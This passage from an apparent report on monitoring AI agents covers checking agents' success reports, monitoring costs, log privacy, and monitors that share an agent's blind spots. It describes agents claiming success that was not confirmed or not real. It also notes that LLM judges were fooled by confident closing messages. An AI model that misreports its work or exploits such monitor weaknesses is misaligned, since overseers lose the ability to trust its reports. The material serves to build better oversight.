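In further runs, the software withheld the agent's report until the program had confirmed the result. If the check failed, the software either waited or told the agent to try again. The software accepted 109 of 112 copying runs, and later observations contradicted none of those 109. The other three ended with an explicit statement that the result was unverified. Half of the copying runs included a 35-second delay that made the deadline impossible to meet. As a result, many copies were late but correctly reported.

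The check covers only what its condition tests. Orzechowski and colleagues compared the size of the copied file but not its contents. Likewise, finding the right payment in the accounting system does not show whether the bank will reject it, so the company also needs to check the payment against the next day's bank statement. It should also compare its records with suppliers' monthly statements to find invoices that never reached the agent.

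The time between an agent's report and the confirmed result is worth recording, because in a real system a growing gap would be an early sign of trouble. *VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) describes a reminder agent that announced success an average of 97 seconds before the reminder service confirmed it. This was a small constructed example with 12 logged events.

### Cost and privacy

Partnership on AI notes that monitoring an agent can cost as much as running it. In the storage experiment, holding back reports until the check succeeded added 5% to 17% to the model charges for the two models with cost data, excluding the cost of the storage service and the checking program.

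*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that companies can't afford to log every reasoning step and tool call, and that too many alerts would overwhelm reviewers. It recommends heavier monitoring where the risk is higher. It cites Anthropic's filters for forbidden content, which at first added about 23% to computing costs. The company then ran a light check on all traffic and the expensive analysis only on suspicious cases, which cut the overhead to about 1%. The saving may be smaller for hidden faults, because the light check might not flag a wrong value that looks plausible.

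The invoice company could guard against this by reviewing a random sample. If a full review costs as much as processing the invoice, reviewing every invoice would double the cost. Reviewing the 10% of invoices that a light check flags, plus a random 2% of the rest, would add about 12%. The random sample contains only 18 invoices a week, but if 5% of the unflagged invoices are wrong and the review recognises them, the company has a 60% chance of finding at least one in the first week and a 94% chance within three weeks.

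Logs also create a privacy risk, because they can collect names, bank details and the contents of private messages in one place. Srikumar and Nguyen want designers to decide from the start what a log contains, who can read it and how long the company keeps it. Calculating the invoice agent's two rates requires only the step, the source and the error type, so most staff never have to see a bank account number.

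How long the company keeps logs should depend on how long a fault can stay hidden. If it deletes all logs after 30 days, the records from week 3 will be gone by the time the invoices stop in week 9. It could keep the counts and error types for a year, and the full contents, with restricted access, for a few months.

### When the monitor makes the same mistakes

Suppose an agent misses 10% of faults and a monitor misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 2% of faults. If the monitor misses every fault that the agent misses, 10% go undetected and the monitor adds nothing. If the monitor is a second language model that reads the same transcript, the undetected share is likely to be between 2% and 10%.

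Advani tested five models as judges of the tau2-bench runs, with several sets of instructions. The best combination of model and instructions had an area under the curve of 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Telling the judges exactly what each task required did not raise the score. They rated runs as more successful when the agent's closing message sounded confident, so wording that could mislead a user also misled the judges.

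A simple statistical classifier trained on the words in runs with known outcomes scored about 0.83 on new tasks. Advani also reports that it found 72% of false successes when it flagged a tenth of the runs, compared with 13% for the best judge. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the judge's figures imply that nearly half the runs in its sample were false successes, so flagging a tenth of the runs could have found little more than a fifth of the false successes. The classifier is still better at ranking runs, but half of its flags at that setting were false alarms. It also did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

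A language model can monitor an agent better when it has clear instructions and good records. Yang and colleagues built a detector that splits a programming agent's report into separate claims and compares each one with the log of the agent's work. It scored 93% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model with a one-sentence instruction. But the people who labelled the reports used the same logs, so if a tool had returned incomplete data that looked normal, both they and the detector would have missed it.

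A monitor helps more when it checks a different source of evidence than when it rechecks the evidence the agent used. If an invoice agent and its monitor both read bank details from a register that someone has altered, both will accept the wrong account. Comparing the account with earlier payments, or calling the supplier on a known number when the account changes, could reveal the problem.

The company can measure such blind spots by planting faulty invoices in a test copy of the system. Even if the monitor catches all 50 of 50 planted faults, its true miss rate for faults of that kind could still be as high as 6%. Someone other than the monitor's designers should choose some of the faults, because designers tend to plant faults they already thought of.
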